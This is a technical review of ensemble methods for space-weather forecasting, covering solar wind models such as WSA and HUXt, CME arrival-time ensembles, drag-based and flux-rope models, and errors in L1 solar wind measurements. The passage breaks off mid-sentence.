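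$\Omega$ is the Sun's rotation rate, $\Delta r$ is the step outward, and $\Delta\phi$ is the spacing in longitude, 2.18 degrees. Wind that flows straight out drifts backward in longitude relative to the rotating Sun, so at each step the speed in a cell moves toward the speed of its neighbor. If a cell has a speed of 400 km/s and the next one 500 km/s, the first speeds up by 12 or 13 km/s over one solar radius. A separate term accounts for the wind's continued acceleration on its way out, which adds about 59 km/s by Earth's distance for wind that starts at 400 km/s.

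HUXt is the time-dependent version of this scheme. Barnard and Owens (2022), in *HUXt*, base it on the inviscid Burgers' equation in one dimension:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + v\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial r} = 0$$

Apart from the added acceleration, each parcel of wind keeps its speed until it runs into slower wind ahead. Fast streams therefore catch up with slow ones and steepen, as they do in a full simulation. Because conditions at the boundary can change with time, HUXt can also include CMEs, which the 2017 scheme could not.

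HUXt reproduces the speeds from full MHD models to within 5%, according to Edward-Inatimi and colleagues' 2026 calibration study. At 400 km/s that is 20 km/s, whereas ambient forecasts typically miss the observed speed by 100 km/s or more. The 5% figure compares HUXt with other models, so it doesn't include errors that they share. But it suggests that forecasters lose little by simplifying the flow if they could otherwise run only a handful of members. HUXt runs 100 members covering 27 days in about five seconds.

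### What the first ensemble achieved

Owens and Riley tested their ensemble on the years 1996 to 2016. They took the near-Sun solar wind speeds from MAS (Magnetohydrodynamic Algorithm outside a Sphere), a model of the corona. They compared the ensemble with a single run of a three-dimensional magnetohydrodynamic model that carried the same speeds to Earth.

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error, 1996–2016 |
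|---|---|
| Single three-dimensional run | 123 km/s |
| Ensemble median | 107 km/s |
| Ensemble mean | 101 km/s |

The improvement is real but hard to interpret, because the two forecasts differ in their wind model as well as in the number of runs. The upwind scheme produces smoother winds with weaker extremes. Smoothing alone lowers this kind of error, because a forecast that puts a sharp stream on the wrong day is penalized twice, for predicting the stream when it was absent and for missing it when it came. Owens and Riley note this and don't treat the lower error as proof of a more useful forecast.

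The test also used one map per solar rotation, so the data below Earth were anywhere from 0 to 27 days old. A real forecast would use daily maps. The test therefore compares the two methods but doesn't show how accurate either would be in operation.

The spread among ensemble members is more informative. In three solar rotations from early 2005, the members mostly agreed when the median predicted slow wind and disagreed widely when it predicted fast wind. On those maps, slow wind was nearly always close to Earth's path, while fast wind was close only at some longitudes. The distribution was often so skewed that the mean fell outside the central 68% of members, so Owens and Riley preferred the median as their single best estimate. The ensemble's probabilities were also more valuable than the single run in a simple model of a user's costs.

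### Random tilts and rotations

Edward-Inatimi, Owens and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Ensemble-Calibration Techniques to Probabilistic Solar-Wind Forecasting*, replaced the grid with random draws and the upwind scheme with HUXt. To make each member, they:

1. Draw a tilt angle from a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{lat}}$.
2. Draw the longitude about which the map tilts, with every longitude equally likely.
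3. Read off the near-Sun speeds along the tilted path.
4. Run HUXt on those speeds out to Earth.
5. Draw a second angle from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{lon}}$, and shift the result in time to represent a rotation in longitude.

They always set $n = 1$, so the path returns to its starting latitude after a full rotation. A tilt moves the path by the full angle at only two longitudes and not at all at two others. With a $\sigma_{\text{lat}}$ of 5 degrees, the displacement at a typical longitude therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.5 degrees.

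The last step, rotating the map, accounts for fast streams that have the right speed and shape but arrive too early or too late, a common error that tilting handles poorly. Seen from Earth, the Sun turns about 13 degrees a day, so rotating the map by 8 degrees moves a stream by about 14.5 hours. Shifting the finished forecast in time has the same effect only if the wind is steady. Once a CME enters the simulation, a time shift is not enough, because rotating the map changes the background wind that the CME runs into.

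### Why the angles are a stand-in

The angles used to tilt a WSA map, such as 5 degrees, are a practical substitute for errors in the magnetogram, the coronal field and the speed formula, and are not themselves measured. Their main advantage is that a forecaster can make a whole ensemble from one coronal run, whereas representing the errors directly would mean running the coronal model again for each member. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues expect the best angles to be larger than the true errors in position, because the angles also have to account for other kinds of error.

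Moving the path can only produce speeds that already exist nearby on the map. If the magnetogram lacks a coronal hole, no tilt will add its fast stream. If the whole map is too fast, most of the members will be too. That may have happened from January to May 2020, when unperturbed WSA-HUXt forecasts averaged 106 km/s above the observed speed. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues suspect a bias in the magnetograms and left those months out of their calibration. Tilting the path would probably have increased the error, because at solar minimum the wind gets faster away from the equator.

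Near solar maximum, the ensemble matches the observed variability only when the tilts and rotations are too large to be physically plausible, which suggests that some important errors are not errors of position. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues propose also perturbing the coefficients of the WSA formula.

### The operational WSA-HUXt ensemble

The University of Reading runs this method as a live forecast, which it developed as part of the Space Weather Empirical Ensembles Package. According to its *Latest HUXt Ensemble Forecast* page, the UK Met Office supplies WSA wind speeds at 21.5 solar radii, based on magnetograms updated daily, and estimates of the speed, direction and width of any CMEs. The system perturbs both inputs and uses HUXt to carry each version to Earth.

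WSA's formula predicts the solar wind speed at Earth's distance, while HUXt adds acceleration as the wind travels outward. The WSA speeds must therefore be reduced before HUXt uses them, to avoid counting the acceleration twice. For the ambient wind, the operational system now uses a $\sigma_{\text{lat}}$ of 5 degrees and a $\sigma_{\text{lon}}$ of 8 degrees, which Edward-Inatimi and colleagues chose as a compromise between reliability and resolution.

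The black line on the main chart is the unperturbed run, which should be close to the standard WSA-Enlil forecast. A white line marks the ensemble median, and colored bands mark the percentiles. Narrow bands mean that the members agree. A forecaster can see whether the unperturbed run lies in the middle of the ensemble or near its edge. The chart also shows the observed speed for the previous five days, which helps reveal a bias that all the members share.

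Reading is also testing a version that corrects the inner boundary before making the ensemble. It compares the model with recent wind measurements from near Earth and from STEREO-A, a spacecraft that orbits the Sun at about Earth's distance, then adjusts the near-Sun speeds so that the model fits the measurements better. Unlike tilting, this can correct a map whose speeds are too high everywhere. The university says this version is less tested and less stable than the main forecast.

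### Ensembles built from different magnetic maps

Another approach is to vary the magnetogram itself and run the coronal model on each version. The first attempts used about ten members, based on maps from different observatories, and covered a single solar rotation. Owens and Riley report that these ensembles gave a more reliable forecast than any of their members.

Nobody has ever had a complete map of the Sun's surface magnetic field, so with real data nobody can separate the error caused by an incomplete map from all the others. Heinemann and colleagues instead simulated the field for one rotation, with synthetic active regions appearing at realistic rates. They saved 27 daily maps and used the map for day 13 as the truth.

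They then made 15 altered maps that imitate the flaws of real ones. One was a synoptic chart, a full map that combines strips taken from the Earth-facing side on successive days, so some strips are weeks older than others. Other maps had polar fields 30% stronger or weaker, coarser or finer detail, or various amounts of smoothing. They ran all 15 maps and the reference map through HUXt, WSA and EUHFORIA (a European MHD model similar to Enlil). For each model, they compared the median of the altered runs with the reference run.

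| Model | How it carries the wind to Earth | Root-mean-square error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUXt | One-dimensional flow, starting from WSA's corona | 59 km/s | 0.75 |
| WSA | Its own simple scheme, which sends out parcels of wind | 87 km/s | 0.51 |
| EUHFORIA | Three-dimensional MHD | 121 km/s | −0.49 |

These are differences between runs of the same model, so they measure sensitivity to the map, not accuracy against the real solar wind. HUXt's low figure therefore doesn't show that it is the best forecast model. EUHFORIA's negative correlation means that the altered maps tended to give slow wind where the reference map gave fast wind, and vice versa. In its reference run, the main fast stream passed about 4 degrees from Earth's latitude, so a small displacement could easily have caused this.

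Using the synoptic chart increased errors the most, by at least 10 km/s in HUXt, 40 km/s in WSA and 70 km/s in EUHFORIA compared with maps based directly on the reference map. Heinemann and colleagues attribute this to the combination of old data and the unseen far side of the Sun.

In all three models, the reference run sometimes fell outside the full range of the altered runs, partly because most of the 15 maps were versions of the same synoptic chart. They shared its out-of-date regions, however much they differed in smoothing or polar strength. The fraction of runs that predict fast wind also isn't a probability, because six levels of smoothing applied to one chart don't represent six equally likely states of the Sun.

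Differences between models were larger still. The operational models differed from two MAS runs on the reference map by 77 to 172 km/s, while changing the map within one model changed its predictions by 59 to 121 km/s. The predictions from all the models, including the MAS runs, spanned 251 km/s on average, but this is a range, so it is naturally larger than a root-mean-square error and shouldn't be compared directly with one. The two MAS runs differed only in how they heated the corona, yet their predictions differed by 87 km/s, a structural error that varying the map can't reveal because both runs used the same one.

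Heinemann and colleagues also tested the idea behind the Owens and Riley scheme by adding the wind at nearby latitudes to each forecast. A band of 4 degrees on either side of Earth reduced the distance between the reference run and the predicted range by 20 to 40%, and a band of 12 degrees reduced it by 61 to 77%. The average width of the range grew from 48 to 106 km/s. This supports sampling nearby latitudes to cover map errors, but the measure includes only how far the reference run lies outside the range. It does not penalize width, so a range from 200 to 900 km/s would have scored almost perfectly.

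### Testing map ensembles against four sets of observations

In *Ensemble Modeling of the Solar Wind Flow with Boundary Conditions*, Hegde, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real maps and observations. Their maps were synchronic, meaning each estimates the Sun's whole surface at a single moment. The ADAPT model produces them by moving older measurements along with the known flows on the surface and adding new data as they arrive. Every 12 hours it produces 12 equally plausible maps, which differ mainly at the poles and on the far side because the model randomly varies the pattern of convection there.

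Hegde and colleagues ran each map through WSA and a three-dimensional MHD model. They compared the results with measurements at Earth, STEREO-A, Solar Orbiter and Parker Solar Probe, which passes much closer to the Sun. The tests covered six periods of about four weeks in 2020 and 2021.

The maps differed most above 70 degrees latitude, but the resulting wind speeds differed most near the equator. Changes in the polar field shift the heliospheric current sheet, the surface that separates outward from inward magnetic field in the solar wind. The edges of the coronal holes and the boundary between slow and fast wind move with it. Along that boundary, the standard deviation of the 12 near-Sun speeds reached 195 km/s, while at high latitudes the speeds hardly changed. This is good evidence for Owens and Riley's starting assumption that uncertainty in the magnetogram appears mostly as an error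 of position.

The spread among ensemble members also depends on where a spacecraft is. In early 2020 the members typically differed by about 100 km/s at Earth but by up to 300 km/s at Parker Solar Probe, and the spread at STEREO-A was generally larger than at either. A few months later, the spread at Parker Solar Probe was about 75 km/s as it approached the Sun and about 300 km/s as it moved away. A single error bar for the whole solar system would often be wrong, as would one based on experience at Earth and applied elsewhere.

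The members' predictions of when a spacecraft would cross the current sheet usually differed by 1 to 1.5 days, which was also the typical timing error of the ensemble mean. If that spread is the full range of the 12 members, it corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 11 hours, or 4 to 6 degrees of solar rotation. Reading's 8 degrees is somewhat larger, as expected if its angles also have to cover errors that don't come from the map.

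The ensemble did less well for wind speed, and its spread was often too small to include the observations. In late May 2020 it predicted a fast stream at Earth that never came, and in June it missed one completely. That September and October, Earth spent about 12 days in one broad stream, which the simulations split into three with slow wind in between. Overall, false fast streams were more common than missed ones. Some of the false streams appeared where the model had the correct magnetic polarity, which suggests that the error came from converting magnetic field to wind speed and not from the position of the current sheet. The simulated slow wind near the Sun was also consistently too fast, often by 100 km/s or more. The researchers had adjusted the model's speeds to suit Earth's distance. Hegde and colleagues compared the curves by eye, so the study identifies the kinds of error but doesn't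 measure how reliable the ensemble's probabilities would be.

Owens and Riley suggested combining the two approaches by sampling displaced paths on every map. With 12 ADAPT maps and 100 paths on each, HUXt would need 1,200 runs, which would take about a minute to simulate 27 days of wind. The angles would probably have to be smaller than Reading's, because the maps would already account for part of the error in position. Still, a fast stream that the WSA formula wrongly creates could appear in most of the runs.

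## CME ensembles: varying the eruption and the wind ahead of it

Forecasters estimate a CME's speed, direction and size from a few hours of coronagraph images taken after it erupts. Most CME ensembles vary these estimates. The solar wind ahead of the CME is also uncertain, but many ensembles use the same wind in every member.

### Fitting a cone to an image

Enlil needs five numbers for a cone CME: the latitude and longitude of its axis, its half-width, its speed, and the time it crosses 21.5 solar radii. Using a cone means assuming that the CME moves straight out from the Sun, keeps the same angular width and expands equally in all directions.

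In NOAA's version of the method, an analyst fits an ellipse to the CME in one image, then keeps the width fixed and fits the same cone to later images. The distance the front travels between images gives the speed.

CMEs heading for Earth, which appear as a halo around the Sun, are the hardest to measure. Seen head-on, a wide, slow CME looks much like a narrow, fast one. An ensemble should therefore pair narrow widths with high speeds instead of drawing the two independently. A side view from a second spacecraft removes much of the ambiguity.

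Lee, Arge and colleagues (2012), in *Ensemble Modeling of CME Propagation*, examined how much the fits could matter for a CME on 15 February 2011. The two STEREO spacecraft were ideally placed, about 90 degrees to either side of Earth, but the full width still ranged from 65 to 85 degrees depending on which bright features the researchers measured. They fitted the cone eight times, resetting the software each time and changing the width by a few degrees and the distance of the front by 0.5 to 1 solar radius. The eight WSA-Enlil runs, which used ADAPT maps for the background wind, gave arrival times that spanned about 13 hours and were nearly centered on the observed arrival.

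The researchers chose the steps between fits, so the 13 hours measure the effect of plausible disagreements but not how often analysts disagree by that much. In *Ensemble Modeling within the WSA-Enlil Solar Wind Model*, Cash, Pizzo and colleagues (2015) proposed using real disagreements. From a NOAA list of 75 events, they selected CMEs for which different people had produced noticeably different fits, and built the ensembles from those differences.

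### From six measurements to a chance of arrival

NASA's Community Coordinated Modeling Center (CCMC) ran CME ensembles in real time from January 2013. *Ensemble modeling of CMEs using the WSA-ENLIL+Cone model* (Mays, Taktakishvili and colleagues, 2015) describes the system and its first year and a half of forecasts.

The measurements come from two coronagraphs in different places. Each one shows only the part of the CME's motion that runs across its line of sight. If $\mathbf{e}_A$ is a unit vector along spacecraft A's line of sight, the matrix $P_A = I - \mathbf{e}_A\mathbf{e}_A^T$ removes the motion in that direction, so the velocity measured from A is $\mathbf{v}_A = P_A\mathbf{v}$. The same holds for spacecraft B. Adding the two equations and solving for the true velocity gives

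$$\mathbf{v} = (P_A + P_B)^{-1}(\mathbf{v}_A + \mathbf{v}_B)$$

The inverse doesn't exist if both spacecraft look along the same line, so the errors are large when the spacecraft are close together or on opposite sides of the Sun.

To build an ensemble, an analyst measures the same feature several times, and the software clears the display after each attempt. Pairing six measurements from each spacecraft gives 6 × 6 = 36 velocities. The software assigns the measured widths to these velocities at random, which discards any link between errors in width and errors in speed. Enlil then runs once for each velocity with its assigned width, and the software looks for a sharp rise in the wind's pressure at Earth. A 48-member ensemble took 130 minutes on 96 processors.

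For a CME on 18 April 2014, the 36 sets had speeds of about 1,300 to 1,600 km/s and pointed 30 to 40 degrees south of the Sun's equator. The CME was wide enough to reach Earth in every run, so the forecast chance of arrival was

$$p = \frac{\text{members that hit}}{\text{all members}} = \frac{36}{36} = 100\%$$

The 36 predicted arrival times ranged from 01:08 to 11:16 on 20 April. They averaged 05:07, and half were within an hour of that. The CME arrived at about 10:20, just inside the range. The members closest to the actual arrival time had lower speeds and narrower widths than most, so the analyst had probably overestimated both.

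For another CME, on 30 January 2014, 13 of 24 ensemble members hit Earth, which gives a 54% chance of arrival. The histogram of arrival times includes only those 13 members, so it applies only if the CME reaches Earth.

### Half the arrivals fell outside the range

Emmons, Acebal and colleagues had already tested the idea on 15 past halo CMEs in *Ensemble forecasting of coronal mass ejections using the WSA-ENLIL with CONED Model* (2013). They used image processing instead of fitting cones by eye, and repeatedly resampled the image data to produce 100 cones for each CME. The actual travel time was within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean for only five CMEs, compared with about ten expected from a normal distribution.

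Mays and colleagues started with 35 CMEs and left out five whose arrival at Earth was ambiguous. Of the other 30, 17 reached Earth. The table compares the two studies using $(N-1)/(N+1)$, the share of observations that should fall between the lowest and highest of $N$ ensemble members.

| Study | CMEs that arrived | Members per ensemble | Arrivals inside the range | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
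| Emmons and colleagues | 15 | 100 | 8 | About 15 |
| Mays and colleagues | 17 | 12 to 48 | 8 | About 16 |

The count for Emmons's ensembles comes from Mays and colleagues. CCMC (2014) counted 14 of 28 arrivals inside the range. Many of these events were probably also in the real-time study.

The rank histogram for the 17 real-time ensembles was U-shaped, with more CMEs arriving after the last member than before the first. On average, the CMEs arrived 5.8 hours later than the ensemble mean, so a shared bias partly explains why arrivals fell outside the predicted range. But moving every ensemble 5.8 hours later would raise the number inside the range only from nine to ten, based on the times in the event table. The study itself counted eight inside the range before any correction.

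The ensembles were also too narrow. Their full range averaged about 20 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 hours for roughly 36 normally distributed members. The root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean was 13.9 hours, nearly three times as large.

The forecast chance of arrival was also overconfident. In nine of the 30 cases the simulated CME hit Earth in every ensemble member, but in three of those nine no CME arrived. Every CME that did arrive was simulated to hit Earth in at least 37% of its ensemble members. Mays and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.15, although the counts in their table give 0.18. Both are better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the observed arrival rate of 57%.

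Repeated measurements by one analyst with one tool mainly show how consistently that person can mark the same feature. They do not reveal errors that recur every time, such as a wrong assumption about the CME's shape. De Koning found that allowing for an unknown shape made the error in one CME's speed five times as large.

Mays and colleagues looked more closely at a CME from 11 April 2013 that arrived 16 hours after the ensemble mean and about 10 hours after the last member. The 36 members had speeds of 850 to 1,200 km/s, but a later analysis gave 850 ± 200 km/s, so the ensemble had left out the slower half of the plausible speeds. The researchers then made ten more ensembles, each changing one setting that the original had kept fixed:

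| Change | Delay in arrival |
|---|---|
| Half-width reduced by 10 degrees | 0.2 to 1.8 hours |
| CME density halved | 3.3 to 4.3 hours |
| CME modeled as a thin shell instead of a solid cloud | Up to 5.6 hours |
| Background wind slowed by 50 km/s | 2.2 to 2.8 hours |

None of these changes alone comes close to explaining a 16-hour error, but several together could explain most of it. The real-time ensembles, however, varied only speed, direction and width. Density also matters, because a heavier CME has more momentum and slows down less. For the extreme CME of July 2012, De Koning found that a five-member ensemble predicted the arrival time much better when it included the CME's mass.

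Errors in the model may also contribute. CMEs faster than about 1,000 km/s usually arrived later than forecast. Mays and colleagues suggest that the simulated clouds had too much momentum and too little magnetic pressure. If so, a wider range of speeds would make the ensemble cover the observed arrival more often but would not correct the cause of the early forecasts.

### A cheaper ensemble based on drag

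Drag-based models replace the full simulation with one equation for the CME's speed $v$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\gamma\,(v-w)\,|v-w|$$

Here $w$ is the speed of the background wind and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the drag. Drag pulls the CME's speed toward that of the wind, and doubling the difference between them makes the change four times as quick. If $w$ and $\gamma$ are constant and the CME starts at distance $r_0$ with a speed $v_0$ above that of the wind, its distance from the Sun is

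$$r(t) = r_0 + wt + \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1+\gamma(v_0-w)t\right]$$

Suppose a CME leaves 21.5 solar radii at 1,000 km/s in a 350 km/s wind, with $\gamma = 0.1\times10^{-7}$ per km. The formula gives:

| Case | Travel time to Earth's distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 47.5 hours |
| Starting speed 100 km/s higher | 44.4 hours |
| Wind 100 km/s faster | 44.3 hours |
| Drag twice as strong | 55.9 hours |
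| No drag | 37.4 hours |

In this example, the wind speed matters about as much as the CME's own speed, and the drag parameter, which forecasters can't measure from an image, may matter more than either. Drag also reduces differences between ensemble members. The two CMEs whose starting speeds differ by 100 km/s differ by only about 33 km/s when they reach Earth's distance.

Dumbović, Čalogović and colleagues (2018), in *Drag-Based Ensemble Model (DBEM) for Coronal Mass Ejection Propagation*, built an ensemble on this equation. They combined each set of cone measurements from the CCMC study with 15 values of $w$ and 15 of $\gamma$, so 48 sets gave 48 × 15 × 15 = 10,800 members. In their example, an ordinary computer ran all of them in 13.5 seconds. *Probabilistic Drag-Based Ensemble Model (DBEM) Evaluation for Heliospheric Propagation of CMEs* (2021) reports that a single run takes under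 0.01 seconds.

The example was a CME from 30 August 2013, which arrived at 01:56 on 2 September. The latest arrival predicted by the Enlil ensemble was about 13:10 on 1 September, nearly 13 hours too early. The drag-based ensemble's 95% interval, from 12:48 on 1 September to 03:46 on 2 September, included the actual arrival time.

Over the whole comparison, however, Enlil did slightly better, with a mean absolute error of 12.8 hours against 14.3 for the drag model. The drag model was also more biased, predicting arrivals 9.7 hours too early on average, compared with 6.1 for Enlil. Dumbović and colleagues used the same average wind for every CME, 350 ± 50 km/s. They treated the 50 km/s as three standard deviations, so one was 17 km/s, far less than the usual error in a forecast of the ambient wind. Their two-dimensional model also ignores latitude, so a CME aimed well to the south counts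 as a hit if its longitude is close enough to Earth's.

Most of the drag ensemble's error comes from its inputs, so the model's short run time is probably more useful for trying a wider range of inputs than for adding members.

### An ensemble with a magnetic flux rope

The flux-rope model in *Ensemble modeling of Coronal Mass Ejection dynamics and forecasts at 1 AU* adds the magnetic forces that launch the CME, gravity, and the mass that piles up in front. Its ensembles also had too little spread, because input errors of ±20% were too small to produce the real arrival uncertainty of about 10 hours. Fast CMEs needed the largest increase in input errors.

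Fast CMEs need larger input errors to produce a 10-hour uncertainty because they spend less time in transit, so the same percentage error adds up to fewer hours. The CCMC results suggest that an uncertainty this large is reasonable for fast CMEs. The seven CMEs in that study with speeds of at least 1,000 km/s had an average error of 13 hours, compared with 12 hours for the ten slower ones.

The inputs that contributed most to the spread in arrival times describe how strongly and for how long magnetic flux feeds the rope during the eruption. Forecasters can't measure these inputs directly in real time, but flare observations could help narrow their ranges, according to the study.

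A model can also predict a CME's arrival time well but get other properties wrong, and tuning an ensemble only on arrival times would not reveal those errors. For a CME in June 1998, the mean predicted travel time was 61.0 hours and the observed time was 59.8 hours. But the model predicted an arrival speed of about 550 km/s and a peak magnetic field of 20 nT, while the measured values were 348 km/s and 12 nT.

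### How much the wind contributes

The background wind alone can change a CME's arrival time by many hours. If a 1,200 km/s cone CME travels through 12 winds, each based on an equally plausible ADAPT map of one quiet solar rotation in 2018, its shock's arrival time varies by about ±7 hours. An error of ±200 km/s in the CME's speed changes the arrival by about ±4 hours, and doubling or halving its mass changes it by about ±2.5 hours. Maps from different observatories vary more than these 12, so the effect of the wind could be larger.

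An ensemble that varies only the CME cannot include uncertainty in the wind ahead of it. *Ensemble Modeling of Successive Halo CMEs* (Lee, Arge and Odstrcil, 2015) reports that changing the magnetic map affected the accuracy of the arrival times but left the ensemble's spread almost the same. Every simulated CME travels through the same modeled wind, so errors in that wind tend to make them all arrive early or all arrive late.

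Varying the wind as well would widen the ensemble's spread, but probably not enough to match the actual error. A window of ±7 hours from 12 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 hours. If this is independent of the 5 hours from the CCMC's cone measurements, the two combine to between 6 and 7 hours, about half of the actual error.

Raza, Singh and Pogorelov (2025) were less pessimistic about the wind, concluding in *The effect of uncertainties in reproducing the ambient solar wind at Earth* that the CME's initial properties contribute most of the arrival-time error. They took 122 WSA-Enlil forecasts from 2012 to 2023, with an average error of 12.31 hours, and compared the simulated wind at L1 with the measured wind while each CME was on its way. They then used three machine learning methods to try to predict the arrival error from those differences and the CME's cone parameters.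 The best combination reduced the average error by 45 minutes.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The CME never ran into the wind that passed L1 before it, so errors at L1 are at best an indirect clue to errors farther back, where the CME was. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that measurements at one point can't capture the whole interaction. The 45-minute improvement is also the best of 51 combinations of method and inputs, so it would probably be smaller on new CMEs. The result is good evidence that L1 measurements are a poor way to correct the arrival time, but it doesn't show how much a more accurate estimate of the wind along the CME's path would help.

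### Weighting members by later images

Once the CME is on its way, forecasters can drop or reweight ensemble members using new images. Heliospheric imagers, wide-angle cameras on spacecraft such as STEREO, can follow the CME far beyond the view of a coronagraph. Forecasters compare the position of the CME's front in an image with the position each member predicts for that time, and give more weight to the members that match.

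Suppose three members put the front at 60, 65 and 70 solar radii at noon and predict travel times of 80, 74 and 69 hours. An image then shows the front at 66 solar radii, with an error of ±3. If the error follows a bell curve, a member that is off by $d$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/(2\times 3^2)}$$

The weights come to 9%, 63% and 28%. The mean travel time changes only from 74.3 to 73.2 hours, but the standard deviation falls from 4.5 to 3.1 hours. This reweighting applies Bayes' rule again, with the original ensemble as the prior and the image as the new observation.

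Raza and colleagues describe a related use of imager data in a 2023 study by Singh and others. Singh and colleagues drew ensemble members from the error bars of each CME's measurements and tracked the real and simulated fronts across the imagers' view. They then used machine learning to correct the predicted arrival time based on how the fronts compared. The average error for six CMEs fell from about 8 hours to about 4. That is a much larger improvement than the L1 correction achieved, but six events are too few to tell how well the method would work on other CMEs.

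Waiting for more images leaves less warning time, and the imagers don't always have a good view of a CME heading for Earth. Weighting also can't correct an ensemble whose members are all wrong in the same direction. If they are all too fast, for example, the slowest one gets nearly all the weight, and the forecast narrows without including the true arrival time.

### Several CMEs at once

An earlier CME changes the wind that the next one meets. Lee, Arge and Odstrcil simulated three CMEs that left the Sun between 2 and 4 August 2011, and found that leaving out one or two of the earlier ones changed how accurately the model predicted when a later one would arrive. Each CME also has an uncertain speed, direction (latitude and longitude), width and start time, so an ensemble for ten CMEs would have to vary at least 50 numbers.

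The storm of May 2024, which reached a Dst of −420 nT, is the clearest example. Soni, Maharana and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive MHD modelling of ten successive CMEs driving a historic geomagnetic storm*, traced it to a series of ten CMEs between 8 and 11 May. They measured the CMEs' speeds from coronagraph images, by fitting a three-dimensional shape to views from two spacecraft, and by following the CMEs on a chart of angle against time. The three methods often gave very different speeds.

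The eighth and ninth CMEs left about 13.5 hours apart in similar directions. If both had kept a constant speed, the choice of method would decide whether they collided before Earth:

| Method | Eighth CME | Ninth CME | Where the ninth catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronagraph images | 1,024 km/s | 953 km/s | Never |
| Three-dimensional shape | 483 km/s | 1,120 km/s | About a quarter of the way to Earth |
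| Angle–time chart | 517 km/s | 650 km/s | About four-fifths of the way |

In an ensemble, the CMEs would collide near the Sun in some members, near Earth in others and not at all in the rest. The arrival times could then form separate groups, and the average might fall in a gap between them. Pizzo and colleagues found a smooth response for single CMEs, but that does not guarantee a smooth response when CMEs can collide.

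Soni and colleagues simulated ten interacting CMEs in EUHFORIA, using several versions of the inputs. The best run matched the storm's timing to within 2 hours and its strength to about 70%. That is impressive for such a complex event, but the researchers could pick the best run only after the storm. They identified the CME inputs as the main limitation.

### Arrival time and storm strength

On 7 January 2014 a CME of about 2,500 km/s left the Sun from near the center of the visible disk. According to Mays, Thompson and colleagues (2015), many forecasters expected it to reach Earth within about 36 hours and cause a strong storm. It struck Earth a glancing blow after 49 hours, and Kp reached only 3−. All 48 members of the CCMC ensemble had predicted a hit, with an average predicted Kp of 7.

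The CCMC system estimates Kp from the rate at which the solar wind opens Earth's magnetic field:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = v^{4/3}\,B_T^{2/3}\,\sin^{8/3}\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the wind speed, $B_T$ is the strength of the field perpendicular to the Sun–Earth line, and $\theta$ is its direction, from 0 degrees for north to 180 for south. Enlil's cone CME provides a speed and a rough field strength but no useful direction. The system therefore calculates Kp for three assumed angles, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, and treats them as equally likely. The last factor in the formula is 0.40, 0.81 and 1 for these angles. The system leaves out a northward field, for which the factor is zero.

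The CME of 11 April 2013 had an almost entirely northward field. The ensemble gave a 62% chance of Kp 8 and no chance of a value below 6, but Kp reached only 3+. When Mays and colleagues applied the formula to solar wind measured by ACE, its average error for the 17 CMEs was only 0.67 Kp units. With Enlil's output, the error of the ensemble mean was about twice that.

Varying the speed and width doesn't supply the missing direction. A less severe set of assumed angles could reduce the bias toward strong storms, but it would still be based on past CMEs rather than the one on its way.

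Flux-rope models do contain a magnetic field, so an ensemble could vary its direction. De Koning tried this in a four-member ensemble for the CME of April 2010, using two directions of twist and two tilts of the rope. Two runs with the same twist but very different tilts produced similar magnetic fields at Earth's distance, which De Koning took as a sign that tilt hardly matters. *Ensemble modeling of Coronal Mass Ejection dynamics and forecasts at 1 AU* treats the rope's orientation, where it crosses Earth and whether it rotates on the way as essential. Its model cannot predict these, so it gives a spread only for the strength of the field. Two runs of one CME are not enough to establish that tilt hardly matters, particularly as Soni and colleagues rate it the most uncertain of the quantities they fit to images.

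### Use in forecast centers

The University of Reading's live HUXt forecast, described earlier, varies both the CMEs and the background wind, which are the two main sources of input error. However, it can't predict the strength of a storm.

NOAA and the Met Office could both run CME ensembles by 2018, but it is less clear whether either center bases its public forecasts on them. De Koning wrote in 2019 that NOAA's single-run forecasts still came without a numerical measure of uncertainty.

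CCMC also hosts the CME Scoreboard, a website where forecasters post arrival times from different models before a CME reaches Earth. The site automatically averages these forecasts, forming an informal multi-model ensemble. The average performs about as well as the better individual methods, but errors remain large. A 2024 analysis by Kay and colleagues, cited in *Ensemble modeling of Coronal Mass Ejection dynamics and forecasts at 1 AU*, found a mean absolute error of 13.2 hours for the posted forecasts, no better than the 12.3 hours of CCMC's first real-time ensembles.

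## Magnetosphere, radiation belt and upper atmosphere ensembles

Models of near-Earth space start from better information than models of the solar wind. Spacecraft at L1 measure the wind shortly before it reaches Earth, so forecasters don't have to infer it from a map of the Sun. But L1 measurements don't exactly match what strikes Earth, and some other inputs, such as the density of the plasma inside the magnetosphere, are far less certain.

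### What a spacecraft at L1 misses

A spacecraft at L1 measures the solar wind at a single point. Its orbit around L1 is wider than the magnetosphere, so most of the plasma it samples passes to one side of Earth. This matters because, as Morley and colleagues point out, the wind is turbulent and contains distinct regions with different speeds and magnetic fields, some only about as wide as the magnetosphere. A spacecraft can therefore record a southward field while a neighboring region with a northward field strikes Earth. The wind also changes as it travels from L1 to Earth.

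Timing is another source of error. Forecasters have to estimate when the plasma will reach the bow shock, where the solar wind slows abruptly in front of the magnetosphere. The simplest estimate treats the wind as a series of flat fronts that face Earth squarely, but real fronts can lean or curve. If the spacecraft is 250,000 km to one side of the Sun–Earth line and a front in a 400 km/s wind leans by 45 degrees, ignoring the lean makes the predicted arrival time wrong by about 10 minutes.

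*Accuracy of Global Geospace Simulations* found that the position of the spacecraft and the angle of the front had only minor effects on errors in simulated geomagnetic indices, except when the front was very oblique. This suggests that the geometry is not the main problem. Patchiness in the solar wind could still cause errors, because even a spacecraft close to the Sun–Earth line can miss a narrow region. The errors also varied more widely when the solar wind was driving the magnetosphere harder, so an error bar based on quiet days would be too small for a storm.

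### Reusing past errors in one-hour blocks

To find out how wrong L1 measurements usually are, Morley and colleagues compared ACE with Geotail, a spacecraft whose orbit sometimes takes it into the solar wind just upstream of the bow shock. They treated Geotail's measurements as the truth, shifted both records in time to the bow shock, and calculated the error in each variable $X$ for every minute:

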